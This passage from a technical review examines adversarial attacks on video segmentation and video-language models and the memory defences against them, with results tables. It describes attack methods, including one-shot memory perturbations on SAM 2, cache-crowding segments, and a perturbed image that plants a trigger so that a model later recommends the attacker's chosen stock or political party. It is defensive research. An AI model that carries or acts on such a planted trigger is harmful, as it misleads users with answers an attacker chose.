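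AUV was almost as effective when it started at frame 20, even though the bank then held only clean entries, including the permanent one. The formula for A_i helps explain this. The current frame's features provide the queries and are also added directly to the sum, so perturbing that frame can spoil the result even if every stored entry is correct.

In all these tests, once the perturbation starts, it stays on every frame until the end of the video. Coverage therefore measures how long the model fails under continuous attack, but not whether the model recovers after the attack stops.

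### Recovery after the perturbation stops

Some evidence on recovery comes from tests that perturb only the prompted frame. Shen and colleagues ran such a test while comparing AUV with versions that had only one of its two objectives. The table gives J&F on DAVIS17, where the score on unaltered video is 92.2.

| Frames used in training | Only the first frame perturbed | Only later frames perturbed | All frames perturbed |
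|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both (AUV) | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

When AUV was applied only to the first frame, the average over the whole video was 23.3, so in most cases the model did not recover during the clean frames.

Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, report an even larger effect with a smaller budget. Their attack, DistractAttack, uses distractors, which are other regions the model might mistake for the target. It runs SAM 2 on a clean and a perturbed copy of the video and collects regions that resemble the target, appear in masks the decoder rejected, or attract attention outside the target. The perturbation then suppresses the target's mask and makes the target's features more like those of the distractors.

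In the one-shot version, the attacker fits a perturbation of 4/255 to the prompted frame of each video and leaves the other frames clean. On 100 videos of 100 frames, SAM 2.1's average J&F fell from 87.2 to 19.6. The attacker used 20 frames to find distractors, but using only the first frame still lowered the score to 22.0. In a related test on object tracking, the model returned an empty mask in 66 per cent of the frames where the object was visible and followed something else in 9 per cent. An operator might notice an empty mask more easily than a wrong one.

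These results show that perturbing the first frame does lasting damage when the perturbation is designed for the memory or fitted to the individual video. DarkSAM's failure in Zhou and colleagues' experiment therefore did not show that the first frame is a poor target, since DarkSAM was designed to remove masks in single images.

Perturbing more frames can make an attack weaker. With the version of AUV trained only on later frames, the score was 13.6 when the first frame was clean and 28.9 when that frame was perturbed too. Similarly, in DistractAttack, applying a single perturbation of 8/255 to every frame of a video gave an average score of 51.0, compared with 19.6 for the one-shot version. This may be because a perturbation present in both the stored entry and the current frame makes them resemble each other again. The ten-step search may also have been too short to find a perturbation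 that worked on 100 frames.

None of these experiments reproduces the storeroom case, in which the first frame is clean, the attack lasts five frames in the middle, and genuine frames follow. Zhou and colleagues' test on a single middle frame suggests that the model can withstand a very brief disturbance, but Shen and colleagues show that it fails during a sustained attack that starts mid-video. A useful test would vary the length of the perturbed segment and count how many clean frames the model needs before it finds the object again.

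### Admitting only reliable frames

SAM2Long is a set of changes to SAM 2's memory that needs no further training. Its admission rule uses the model's own scores. Starting with the most recent frame and working backwards, it fills the bank with frames that satisfy

$$\text{IoU}_i>\delta_{\text{IoU}}\quad\text{and}\quad o_i>0,$$

where IoU_i is the predicted IoU of the selected mask, o_i is the occlusion score and δ_IoU is a fixed threshold. The rule therefore skips frames in which the object seems to be hidden or poorly outlined.

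This could help if a forger replaces frames 48 to 52 with an empty doorway. The forgery looks like an occlusion to the model, so the occlusion score should be negative and the bank should still hold frames 31 and 42 to 47 when the man returns in frame 53. The rule protects less if the model confidently outlines the shelf, because both scores are then high and the wrong masks enter the bank. It also exempts the prompted frame, which one-shot attacks perturb.

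*CroBIM-V* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MQC-SAM, a stricter system for satellite video that builds on SAM 2 and finds its target from a written description. Before MQC-SAM stores the first memory entry, it compares the mask with the movement in the frames that follow. It adds neighbouring areas that move like the object and removes areas that move differently, but keeps regions that the model identified with high confidence. Later frames enter the short-term memory only if their features differ enough from those of recent frames, and the system gives less weight to locations where the decoder's confidence is low.

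Requiring new content avoids storing nearly identical frames, but a manipulated frame is likely to meet that requirement. Protection then depends on the decoder's confidence, which an attacker can try to raise. The check on the first mask is more promising because it uses evidence from other frames, but it corrects only the mask. The memory entry also contains the picture's features, which a perturbation would still affect.

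### Keeping several candidate histories

SAM 2 commits to one mask per frame, even if another candidate scored almost as well. SAM2Long instead keeps P histories, each with its own memory bank. Every history produces three masks for the new frame, which gives 3P candidates. The score of history p with candidate k is

$$S_{p,k}[t]=S_p[t-1]+\log(\text{IoU}_t^{p,k}+\epsilon),$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The P candidates with the highest totals continue, and the best history at the end of the video supplies the final masks.

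For example, suppose one history has predicted IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 over three frames, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. SAM 2 would have chosen the first history's mask in the first frame, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8, and discarded the second history. SAM2Long adds the logarithms of each history's IoUs, which ranks the histories in the same order as multiplying the IoUs. The products are 0.32 and 0.65, so SAM2Long ranks the second history higher. If the occlusion scores indicate that all the histories are uncertain, SAM2Long keeps candidates with different predicted IoUs, since these usually correspond to different masks.

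The final choice requires the complete video, so a live system would have to act on a provisional one. The additional computation is small because the image encoder, which contains 212 million of the large model's 224 million parameters, still runs only once per frame.

Ding and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 J&F points over SAM 2 in twelve comparisons on long or difficult videos, with a maximum of 5.3. The same comparisons with the newer SAM 2.1 give an average gain of 2.4 points. The videos contain occlusions and reappearing objects, but no attacks. An attacker could try to raise the predicted IoU of a wrong mask, which would make the model select the wrong history.

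### Separate entries for look-alike objects

A memory of recent frames may contain little to help distinguish the target from a similar object. MQC-SAM therefore keeps a separate store of examples from confusing scenes. It compares its preferred interpretation of a frame with an alternative using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A low value means the model can hardly distinguish the two interpretations. The system saves the frame's features if the divergence is low and another score, based on confidence and the stability of the mask, is high enough. Saved examples remain available however old they are, so if a second man in a similar coat appears, the model could retrieve an example from much earlier in the video.

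On 29 satellite videos, the baseline had a J&F score of 65.5. Checking the first mask alone raised it to 69.9, and the new memory alone, which includes both the short-term rules and the store for look-alikes, raised it to 67.8. Both changes together raised it to 71.2. The best competing system scored 56.2, but most of the 15-point lead comes from the baseline, which already used SAM 2. The videos contain clouds, bridges and objects that look alike, but Jiang and colleagues did not test the system against attacks.

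The store for look-alikes could also help an attacker. The system saves an example when the target and another region are hard to tell apart, and DistractAttack works by creating this confusion. If the model then produces a stable, confident mask of the wrong region, the system may save that region and keep it for a long time.

### Memory defences under attack

Shen and colleagues tested AUV on SAM 2.1 with several changes to its memory. These include SAMURAI, which uses the object's motion to select memories, and DAM4SAM, which uses a memory designed to handle distractors. Shen and colleagues also discarded a random share of the memory entries at each frame, but always kept the prompted entry. The table gives J&F on DAVIS17 with mask prompts.

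| Memory | J&F under AUV |
|---|---|
| Standard SAM 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 25% of entries discarded | 15.8 |
| 75% of entries discarded | 18.2 |
| SAM2Long | 15.9 |
| DAM4SAM | 15.8 |
| SAMURAI | 20.7 |

Without an attack, the standard model scored 89.0 and SAM2Long 89.4. All the changes helped slightly, but SAM2Long and DAM4SAM helped less than randomly discarding three quarters of the memory entries. This is consistent with the result for mid-video attacks, since better entries can't repair the features of a perturbed current frame. It is unclear whether Shen and colleagues recomputed the perturbation for each memory. If they did not, an adaptive attacker could probably do more damage.

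Gebremedhin and colleagues recomputed DistractAttack against a defence taken from SAM2Long. The defence multiplies each stored key by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, giving the largest factor to the entry with the highest occlusion score, which it treats as the most reliable. If two keys both have an attention score of 4 before the softmax, the smallest and largest factors change the scores to 3 and 5, and the more reliable entry gets 7.4 times the weight of the other. But if both scores are −4, they become −3 and −5, and the less reliable entry gets the larger weight. The defence therefore favours reliable entries only when their attention scores are positive.

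The study measured the average overlap between predicted and true boxes on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.836 on unaltered video. The defence raised the score from 0.420 to 0.476 with a perturbation on every frame, and from 0.076 to 0.101 with a one-shot perturbation. Combining the defence with adversarial training raised these scores to 0.532 and 0.133, respectively.

Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works when every frame is attacked. When the attacker used 15 optimisation steps instead of ten, the undefended model's score fell from 0.420 to 0.343. That drop is larger than the gain from the memory defence, so the defended model might also score lower against an attacker that uses more steps.

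The attacker does not need to know how a system manages its memory. Perturbations fitted to one variant of SAM 2.1 also worked on the others, including SAM2Long, SAMURAI and DAM4SAM. One-shot perturbations left scores between 0.076 and 0.192 on variants they were not fitted to. All these variants use the same trained weights and differ mainly in how they manage memory, so changing only the memory leaves a shared weakness in place.

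An operator can also correct the model by marking the object again. Shen and colleagues simulated this by supplying a true mask at regular intervals. AUV remained effective at every interval they tried, even when the model received a true mask every other frame. A new mask corrects the memory, but the next frame is still perturbed. A single correction could be much more useful after a one-shot attack, because the later frames are clean, but neither study tested this.

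## Segments that crowd out or outlast the memory of streaming models

A video-language model that processes live footage often has to answer questions about scenes that have already passed. Its information about those scenes comes from the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens up to a fixed limit. A manipulated segment can crowd out other evidence in the cache, and it can keep affecting answers after the system has deleted the segment.

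### How a streaming model chooses what to keep

In *KeyMem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models that receive video in four-second chunks. After each chunk, the language model adds the keys and values of the new visual tokens to its cache. If the cache exceeds its budget of B tokens, a retention rule scores all the visual tokens and keeps the B with the highest scores. The system does not store the video, so it can't recover an evicted token. It also has to choose which tokens to keep before anyone has asked a question.

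The researchers used simplified versions of three common scoring rules:

- The attention rule scores a token by how much attention the newest chunk gives it in the model's last layer.
- The value rule uses the length (norm) of the token's value vector, and lowers the score if the token resembles the one before it.
- The merge rule scores a token by how much it differs from the one before it.

Eviction also changes the influence of the tokens that remain. *PeekKV* gives the exact effect within one layer. If a token j had the attention weight α_j for some query, evicting it changes the weight of every other token i from α_i to

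$$\tilde\alpha_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_j}.$$

The formula, from *PeekKV* (2026), also holds for a group of evicted tokens if α_j stands for their combined weight. Suppose tokens showing the man at the storeroom door have 0.4 of the weight, a captioned segment has 0.3 and the remaining footage has 0.3. If the system evicts the tokens showing the man, the captioned segment's weight rises to 0.5, although its own tokens are unchanged. According to *MomentKV* (2026), standard eviction methods all redistribute the lost weight in this way, however they score the tokens.

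### How captions filled an eight-second memory

In these tests, Qwen2.5-VL produced 64 visual tokens per second, so a budget of 512 tokens held eight seconds of video. The storeroom's manipulated second would fill at most an eighth of that memory. An attacker would need a longer segment to crowd out most of the evidence. For example, holding a phone in front of the lens and playing captioned footage for 20 seconds would produce 1,280 tokens.

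Song and colleagues built 30 test streams, each from six ten-second clips of different actions, with a 20-second stress segment after the third clip. At the end of the stream, the model answered one question about each clip by choosing among five actions. The wrong options never appeared in the stream, and random guessing would score 20 per cent. The stress segments contained fast motion, rapid cuts, captions, flicker or camera shake, and a calm segment served as the control. The captioned version added a caption bar, a ticker and a clock to the same calm footage, so any difference from the control came from the added text.

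With the value rule on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captioned segment filled 84 per cent of the memory, and accuracy over all six clips fell from 79.4 to 58.3 per cent. The figures imply that accuracy fell more on the clips after the segment than on those before it, although Song and colleagues emphasize the loss of older evidence. On the three earlier clips, accuracy was 73.3 per cent in the control and at least 58.9 per cent under every kind of stress. Since each half of the stream had the same number of questions, accuracy on the later clips must have fallen from 85.5 per cent to 57.7 or less. A likely reason is that the caption tokens kept their high scores, so the memory dropped tokens from quieter scenes soon after they arrived. An attacker could therefore play the captions before a theft as well as after it.

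This was the largest drop that any stress segment caused in the main tests. With a 16-second memory, the value rule's accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 80.0 per cent under the worst kind of stress. The merge rule was less sensitive even with an eight-second memory, falling from 86.1 to 79.4 per cent. The attention rule scored only 45.6 per cent even with the calm segment. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, it scored 75.0 per cent, the best of the three. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule that works on one model will work on another.

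### Ranks, caps and random draws

KeyMem is an addition to an existing scoring rule that requires no training. Its aim is to control temporal occupancy, the share of the memory held by one stretch of the video. It first replaces each token's score s_i with its rank among the n candidates:

$$u_i=\frac{\text{rank}(s_i)}{n-1}.$$

The ranks start at 0, so three tokens with scores of 2, 3 and 900 get the values 0, 0.5 and 1. An extreme score gives no more advantage than any other top score. But ranking alone does not stop a segment from filling the memory, because a segment with a thousand high-scoring tokens can still take the thousand highest ranks.

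KeyMem's next step prevents this by dividing the stream into fixed buckets of W seconds and letting each bucket keep at most ρB tokens, rounded down, where ρ is a chosen fraction. In the tests, W was ten seconds and ρ was 0.1875, so with B = 512 each bucket could keep 96 tokens. If a bucket has more, only the highest-ranked ones remain eligible. The system applies this cap after every chunk, even when the memory still has room.

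If too many eligible tokens remain, KeyMem chooses among them with a partly random draw. Each token gets the value

$$z_i=\frac{u_i}{\tau}+g_i,\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log\xi_i),$$

and the system keeps the tokens with the highest values. The number ξ_i lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a random-number generator that depends on a secret key. The constant τ controls how closely the draw follows the ranks. At the tested setting of 0.5, the highest-ranked token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn first as the lowest-ranked one. Someone who knows the model, the scores and every setting, but not the key, cannot predict exactly which tokens will survive.

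A four-second chunk can add at most 192 eligible tokens to a full memory of 512, so this draw keeps 512 of up to 704 tokens. Song and colleagues prove that each token then has at least a 16.1 per cent chance of being kept, whatever its rank. If all the weights were equal, the chance would be 512/704, or 73 per cent. But the system repeats the draw after every chunk, and even at 73 per cent per draw, only 4 per cent of the tokens would remain after ten draws.

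The decide-once variant gives each token a single random number on arrival and keeps it for the token's whole life, so a token with a favourable number keeps its advantage in later rounds. In a 200-second stream whose ranks never change, the guaranteed chance of survival is 4.1 per cent, whereas the guarantees for repeated draws multiply to less than 0.001 per cent. Ranks do change in practice, but the variant still helped. In 200-second streams, the model answered 59.7 per cent of questions about clips more than 100 seconds old with decide-once, compared with 41.4 per cent with repeated draws.

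### The limit on a segment's share

The cap limits how many tokens any segment can keep. A segment of L seconds may start partway through a bucket, so it overlaps at most ⌈L/W⌉ + 1 buckets, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each bucket holds at most ⌊ρB⌋ tokens, which gives

$$\text{tokens from the segment}\;\le\;(\lceil L/W\rceil+1)\,\lfloor\rho B\rfloor .$$

The proof does not depend on the scores or the random draws, so the limit holds whatever the segment shows. The 20-second segment can overlap at most ⌈20/10⌉ + 1 = 3 buckets, so the limit is 3 × 96 = 288 tokens, or 56 per cent of the memory. If the segment starts exactly where a bucket starts, it overlaps only two buckets, and the limit is 192 tokens, or 37.5 per cent. An attacker who knows where the buckets start can time the segment to get the higher limit. In the tests, a captioned segment after the first clip filled 37.5 per cent of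 the memory when aligned with the buckets and 54.0 per cent when the bucket boundaries were shifted by five seconds. Without KeyMem, it filled 89.1 per cent on average over the three scoring rules.

The limit does not prevent a very short forged segment from displacing the genuine footage right around it. A one-second segment could overlap two buckets, so the formula allows it 192 tokens, but it produces only 64. If it falls inside one bucket and all its tokens rank highly, it takes 64 of the 96 places there and leaves 32 for the other nine seconds. The random draw cannot restore the displaced tokens because it takes place after the cap has removed them.

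A cap also applies to important genuine footage. If the 20 seconds show the theft itself, KeyMem keeps at most 288 of the 1,280 tokens and may later evict more. Robust averages put rare genuine events at the same disadvantage, as described earlier. Without any allocation by time, however, a short genuine event may lose all its tokens. *ProtoKV*, a system for questions that arrive late, addresses the risk that later updates evict or dilute a brief, decisive cue. It condenses older footage into a fixed-size summary instead of keeping individual tokens.

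### Comparison with other retention rules

A system can also divide its memory equally across the elapsed time. *DeltaS* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the older footage into four spans of equal length and gives each the same number of places, because its token scores tended to be higher near the start of a stream. If a span has too few tokens to fill its places, the highest-scoring tokens from any other span can take them, so no span has a fixed upper limit.

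Song and colleagues tested a similar rule with eight spans, which they call equal spans. Under this rule, a busy segment's share of the memory is close to its share of the elapsed time, so an attacker gains more by acting early. A 20-second segment that ends after 30 seconds makes up 67 per cent of the stream so far, and its measured share of the memory peaked at 68.5 per cent. One that ends after 70 seconds makes up 29 per cent of the stream, and its share of the memory peaked at 27.1 per cent.

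*InfiniPot-V* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) always keeps the newest frames. It divides the remaining places in memory between older tokens whose keys differ most from those at the same position in recent frames, and tokens with the longest value vectors. On unaltered video, with a limit of about 6,000 tokens, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8 per cent on MLVU, a long-video benchmark, the same as with its usual 50,000. On Video-MME, its score fell only from 63.9 to 62.8 per cent. But both criteria can favour an unusual segment, and neither limits how much of the memory that segment can take up.

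Nexus Sampling, a method for text models, replaces the choice of the highest scores with a weighted random draw. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Without Compromise*, argue that a fixed cut-off treats small fluctuations as final. A token that ranks just below the cut-off once is gone, even if it would have ranked above it in every other round. With a random draw, its chance of surviving E rounds is the product of the chances in each round:

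$$S_j(E)=\prod_{e=1}^{E}q_j^{(e)} .$$

This product stays above zero, but over many rounds it can become very small, as it does with KeyMem's repeated draws.

The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy under the five kinds of stress, with an eight-second memory. For rules that depend on a separate scoring rule, it shows the average of their results with all three scoring rules. "Cap only" is KeyMem with almost no randomness in the draw.

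| Retention rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory, no eviction | 80.6 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Scoring rule alone | 64.4 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| InfiniPot-V | 60.0 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Nexus Sampling | 32.8 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Equal spans | 66.7 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| Cap only | 67.2 | 79.1 | 73.9 |
| KeyMem | 67.2 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Decide-once | 70.0 | 80.9 | 73.9 |

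The rules that allocate memory by time performed about equally well, and the random draw in KeyMem gave no measurable benefit over equal spans or the cap alone. Part of the time-based rules' advantage over the scoring rules comes from fixing the attention rule, which also failed on calm footage. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, equal spans raised the lowest accuracy from 42.2 to 80.0 per cent with the attention rule, from 58.3 to 79.4 with the value rule, and from 79.4 to 81.7 with the merge rule.

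The comparison with the two published methods is less certain. InfiniPot-V normally chooses tokens separately in each layer and lets the cache grow to a larger limit before compressing it. Song and colleagues kept the same tokens in all layers and compressed the cache after every chunk. Nexus Sampling had to work with video, where most of the attention went to the newest chunk. Some of the gap may come from these changes.

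Differences were also smaller on StreamingBench, which had no added stress segments. With about 28 seconds of memory, KeyMem raised the value rule's accuracy from 63.0 to 66.2 per cent, and equal spans raised the attention rule's accuracy from 66.0 to 67.8 per cent. The model scored 69.3 per cent with full memory.

### Why a limit on memory share does not guarantee accuracy

When the captioned segment came directly after the first clip, it took up to 68.5 per cent of the memory with equal spans, while the cap limited it to 37.5 per cent. Yet the model answered more questions about the first clip correctly with equal spans (91.1 per cent) than with the cap only (86.7 per cent) or with KeyMem (82.2 per cent). It scored 93.3 per cent with full memory and 56.7 per cent with the scoring rules alone.

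The cap did worse because it also discards evidence. The first clip produces 640 tokens and fills one bucket, so the cap keeps only 96 of them, even though the memory is nearly empty at that point. After 30 seconds the three buckets hold 288 tokens. The cap prevents the segment from taking the other 224 of the 512 places, but leaves them unused. By then, equal spans still held 23.2 per cent of the first clip's tokens, and the capped rules held 15.0 per cent.

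The surviving tokens may also lack the information needed to answer the question. With the value rule on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no allocation by time raised the lowest accuracy above 55.6 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent with full memory. Even if every relevant token survives, a manipulated segment can interfere when the model reads the memory to answer a question.

### An attacker who simulates the memory

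Song and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the model, the retention rule, the earlier footage and the questions. The attacker could not alter pixels or query the deployed system, but could run a copy of it. For each stream, the attacker had 16 natural 20-second segments and two starting times, which made 32 choices. None of the segments showed an action from the stream or the answer options.

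For the token attack, the attacker chose the segment that left the fewest tokens from the three earlier clips, and for the answer attack, the one that most reduced the model's preference for the correct answers. The attacker could simulate KeyMem exactly if the key had leaked, but otherwise had to simulate it with other keys. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an eight-second memory on the three earlier clips, with calm footage and under the answer attack.

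| Retention rule | Attention, calm | Attention, attack | Value, calm | Value, attack | Merge, calm | Merge, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 86.7 | 64.4 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 86.7 | 64.4 |
| Scoring rule alone | 27.8 | 22.2 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| Equal spans | 85.6 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 58.9 | 84.4 | 71.1 |
| Cap only | 70.0 | 46.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 | 87.8 | 72.2 |
| KeyMem, leaked key | 71.5 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 52.2 | 83.0 | 67.4 |
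| KeyMem, secret key | 71.5 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Decide-once, leaked key | 77.0 | 58.9 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 82.6 | 70.4 |
| Decide-once, secret key | 77.0 | 61.1 | 79.6 | 67.3 | 82.6 | 73.8 |

With full memory the model evicts nothing, but its accuracy still fell from 86.7 to 64.4 per cent. Under the rules that allocate memory by time, the attack changed the share of surviving tokens from the earlier clips by at most one percentage point. Most of the damage therefore came from interference, not eviction. This interference probably occurs because the segment's tokens compete with the evidence for attention, as in the earlier weight calculations, although the study did not measure this.

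This attack was probably stronger because the attacker knew the exact questions. If several segments each change a few close answers by chance, an attacker who tries all 32 can pick the most harmful one. In a real storeroom, the attacker may not know what the operator will ask.

Eviction still causes separate harm. The token attack lowered the value rule's accuracy from 73.3 to 56.7 per cent, but lowered that of the rules that allocate by time by at most 5.5 points. In another test, the attacker could use only segments that did not change whether any of the full-memory model's answers was correct. Accuracy then fell by 14.4 points with the value rule alone, by 6.7 with the merge rule, and by at most 4.4 with any rule that allocates by time. Controlling each period's share of memory therefore prevents most of the damage from eviction, but it does not remove the interference.

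Keeping the key secret helped KeyMem somewhat. With the attention rule, accuracy was 8.4 points higher than when the key was leaked. The difference was 9.5 points with the value rule and 4.4 with the merge rule. The advantage grew as the attacker searched more choices. With the attention rule, it rose from 0.2 points with one choice to 13.3 with 64, though the 64-choice search used only 15 streams and one pair of keys. Accuracy kept falling as the search grew, even with a secret key.

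The attacker can also partly make up for not knowing the key by averaging simulations over several keys. With the value rule, averaging over three keys lowered KeyMem's accuracy from 61.7 to 58.1 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent when the key was leaked. Averaging gave no advantage with the merge rule. Even with a secret key, KeyMem was not reliably better than equal spans, a simpler rule that uses no key. Equal spans beat it by 19.4 points with the attention rule, and the differences with the value and merge rules were small. Decide-once with a secret key beat equal spans by 8.4 points with the value rule but lost by 14.4 points with the attention rule.

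### Long segments and permanent overlays

The cap stops working once a segment covers too many buckets. Six buckets of 96 tokens can hold 576, more than the whole memory of 512, so the formula gives no useful limit for segments longer than 40 seconds. Song and colleagues tested a 60-second captioned segment in a four-minute stream. With the value rule, accuracy was 18.9 per cent without allocation by time, 24.1 with the cap only and 40.4 with KeyMem. Equal spans reached 52.2 per cent and decide-once 64.4, compared with 73.3 for full memory.

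When an overlay runs through the whole stream, a time-based rule has no normal period to protect. With captions, a ticker and a clock in every frame, the value rule scored between 18.1 and 24.1 per cent under every allocation, close to guessing. Full memory scored 64.4 per cent on the same footage, so the text did not hide all the evidence. The value rule probably kept tokens from the text in each period and discarded those that showed the action. A better scoring rule could help more here than a time-based rule. With the merge rule, decide-once reached 48.1 per cent.

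These tests include only questions about recognisable actions, and the adaptive attack covers one model and a small set of natural segments. On this evidence, equal spans is a reasonable default for an operator who needs older footage, as Song and colleagues also conclude. A fixed cap is useful when a system must limit a burst's share of memory from the start, and a secret key is worth adding only if attackers may simulate the memory.

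### Influence after deletion

Even if the storeroom's system detects the forged second and deletes its tokens from the cache, tokens from later frames may already have attended to the forged ones, and their stored keys and values can still carry some of that information. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports an informal observation of this effect in text. A language model could sometimes reproduce a family name that had appeared before a passage, even though the system reused only the passage's part of the cache.

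Many recent models also have a second kind of memory that cache eviction does not affect. The Qwen3.5 model that Kwon and colleagues used has 24 layers that update a fixed-size state and eight that keep a growing KV cache. After 60 seconds, 14.1 per cent of the heads in the fixed-state layers retained at least half of an earlier contribution. Deleting a segment's keys and values from the cache would not remove what the segment contributed to the fixed-size state. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit this with a manipulated segment.

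*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a manipulated image can keep influencing a model later in a conversation. It does not test video. An attacker with full access to the model adds a perturbation of at most 8/255 to an image at the start of the conversation. The attacker wants the model to respond normally until the user asks a trigger question, such as which stock to buy, and then give the attacker's chosen answer.

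The ordinary version of this attack, from earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein, relies on the image staying available to the model. When Dobre and colleagues masked the image before the trigger question, so that no later token could attend to it, the attack never succeeded. Masking has the same effect as evicting the image's cache entries if the other tokens keep their positions.

The researchers then designed an attack that expects the mask. With x̃ for the perturbed image and c for the conversation between the first question and the trigger, the attacker minimises

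$$L(\tilde x)=-\log P(y_a\mid \tilde x,t_a)+\mathbb{E}_c\big[-\log P(y_\star\mid \text{mask}(\tilde x),c,t_\star;KV(\tilde x,c))\big].$$

The first term keeps the answer y_a to the first question t_a normal. The second term raises the probability, averaged over many conversations, that the model gives the attacker's answer y⋆ to the trigger t⋆ after the image is masked. The image can affect the second term only through KV(x̃, c), the keys and values computed for later tokens while the image was still visible.

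On Qwen3-VL-8B, this attack succeeded roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time when the target was a stock or a political party, and 40 to 60 per cent when it was a car or a phone. It could work even if the model had access to the image only while answering the first question. The effect weakened as conversations grew longer, but training the attack on longer conversations helped. After 100 turns, it still worked for 85 per cent of images when the attacker used the best of three versions of each image, and for 42 per cent on average across the versions. The longest conversation had 40,676 tokens, about as many as ten and a half minutes of video would produce in the KeyMem tests.

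Replacing the conversation with a summary did not remove the image's influence if the system kept the summary's original keys and values. The attack succeeded in 89 per cent of conversations when the image stayed visible until the model had written the summary, and in 70 per cent when it was masked after the first answer. These figures also use the best of three versions. An attack counted as failed if the target's keywords appeared in the summary or an earlier reply, so the summary text did not simply pass on the answer.

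A further test supports the view that the cache carries the attack. Dobre and colleagues kept the text of conversations in which the attack had worked and recomputed the cache with the clean image. The attack then failed every time. When they took text generated with the clean image and computed its cache with the perturbed image, the attack succeeded in 57 or 92 per cent of cases, depending on when the attack had been trained to expect the mask.

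It is unclear how well this would carry over to streaming video. The masking tests kept all the text that followed the image, but a small video memory would soon evict many of the tokens that attended directly to the manipulated segment. The influence would then have to pass through later tokens, and might fade. The attack also requires an optimised perturbation, and its ordinary version left no measurable effect after masking, so an unoptimised forgery might not have a lasting effect either.

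If the effect does occur in video, limits on temporal occupancy would not contain it. KeyMem assigns a token to a bucket by the time of its frame, so a token from genuine footage counts as genuine even if it has absorbed information from a manipulated segment. To remove that information, the system would have to restore a cache saved before the segment and reprocess the frames that came after the segment. In the storeroom clip, it would restore the state from frame 47 and recompute from frame 53. This requires a recording of the later frames, which the streaming systems tested here do not keep.

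## Input cleaning, adversarial training and guaranteed voting

A defender can clean a video before the model processes it, train the model on attacked videos, or have the model classify separate segments of the video and count the predictions as votes. Cleaning and adversarial training mainly target bounded perturbations.

### What survives sampling and pooling

Video-language models skip frames and merge tokens, which might weaken a perturbation before it reaches the language model. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIDDoS* that these steps filter out noise spread over the picture. Their attack makes a model write very long answers, so that it responds too late to be useful. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered a yes-or-no question in two tokens. Bounded noise left the length at 2.0 tokens, while a visible 96-by-96-pixel patch in every frame raised it to 172.6.

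This comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the patch could also change each pixel by any amount. Pooling weakens random noise, but an attacker can choose changes that add up instead of cancelling, as in the attacks on forgery detectors.

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that bounded noise can still have an effect. They trained a network to perturb every frame by at most 16/255, using a small open model as the practice target. They then tested the perturbed videos on seven other models without access to those models' internals. The table gives scores on MMBench-Video, where a language model grades the answers.

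| Model | Unaltered video | Perturbed video | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 10% |

The attack transferred to every model but did only modest damage. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 22.8 per cent, is relative to the drop in score caused by the best older attack. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell by 0.18, compared with 0.17 under the older attack. The comparison does not include random noise of the same strength, so part of the damage may come from poorer picture quality.

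Tang and colleagues' patch transferred between similar scenes. A patch computed on one set of driving videos made LLaVA-NeXT-Video generate 487 tokens on another set, where it normally generated three. On general videos, the same patch produced answers of 63 tokens, shorter than the model's usual 89. Tang and colleagues did not test transfer between models. Their results also vary between experiments. For the same model and dataset, they report 394.6 tokens in the main test, 172.6 in the comparison with noise and 487 in a test of decoding settings. The rise from 172.6 to 371.4 tokens when the model processed eight frames instead of 16 is smaller than this variation, so it may have causes other than the number of frames.

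### Perturbing only a few frames

Both attacks alter every frame, partly because the attacker may not know which frames a model will read. Zhang and colleagues note that perturbing only some frames may fail against a model with a different sampling rule. In the storeroom clip, the eight sampled frames include none of frames 48 to 52, so perturbing those frames could not affect the answer.

If the model reads all 100 frames, an attacker who can alter five of them controls 5 per cent of the pixel values. If each value has the same small effect on the output, the attacker must perturb those five frames by 160/255, which anyone would notice, to match the total effect of perturbing all 100 by 8/255. Attention can reduce the attacker's disadvantage. With a score advantage of s = 3, the five frames hold 51 per cent of the attention weight, so an attacker can try to raise their scores as well as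 change their content.

Attacks that perturb only a few frames can succeed in practice. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack that fooled video recognition models by perturbing one frame. In the segmentation tests described earlier, perturbing only the prompted frame did lasting damage. Neither result shows how many frames an attacker would need to perturb to fool a transformer that classifies a clip or answers questions about it. A useful test would keep ε fixed, vary the number and position of the perturbed frames, and make sure that the model samples them.

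### Checking frames against their neighbours

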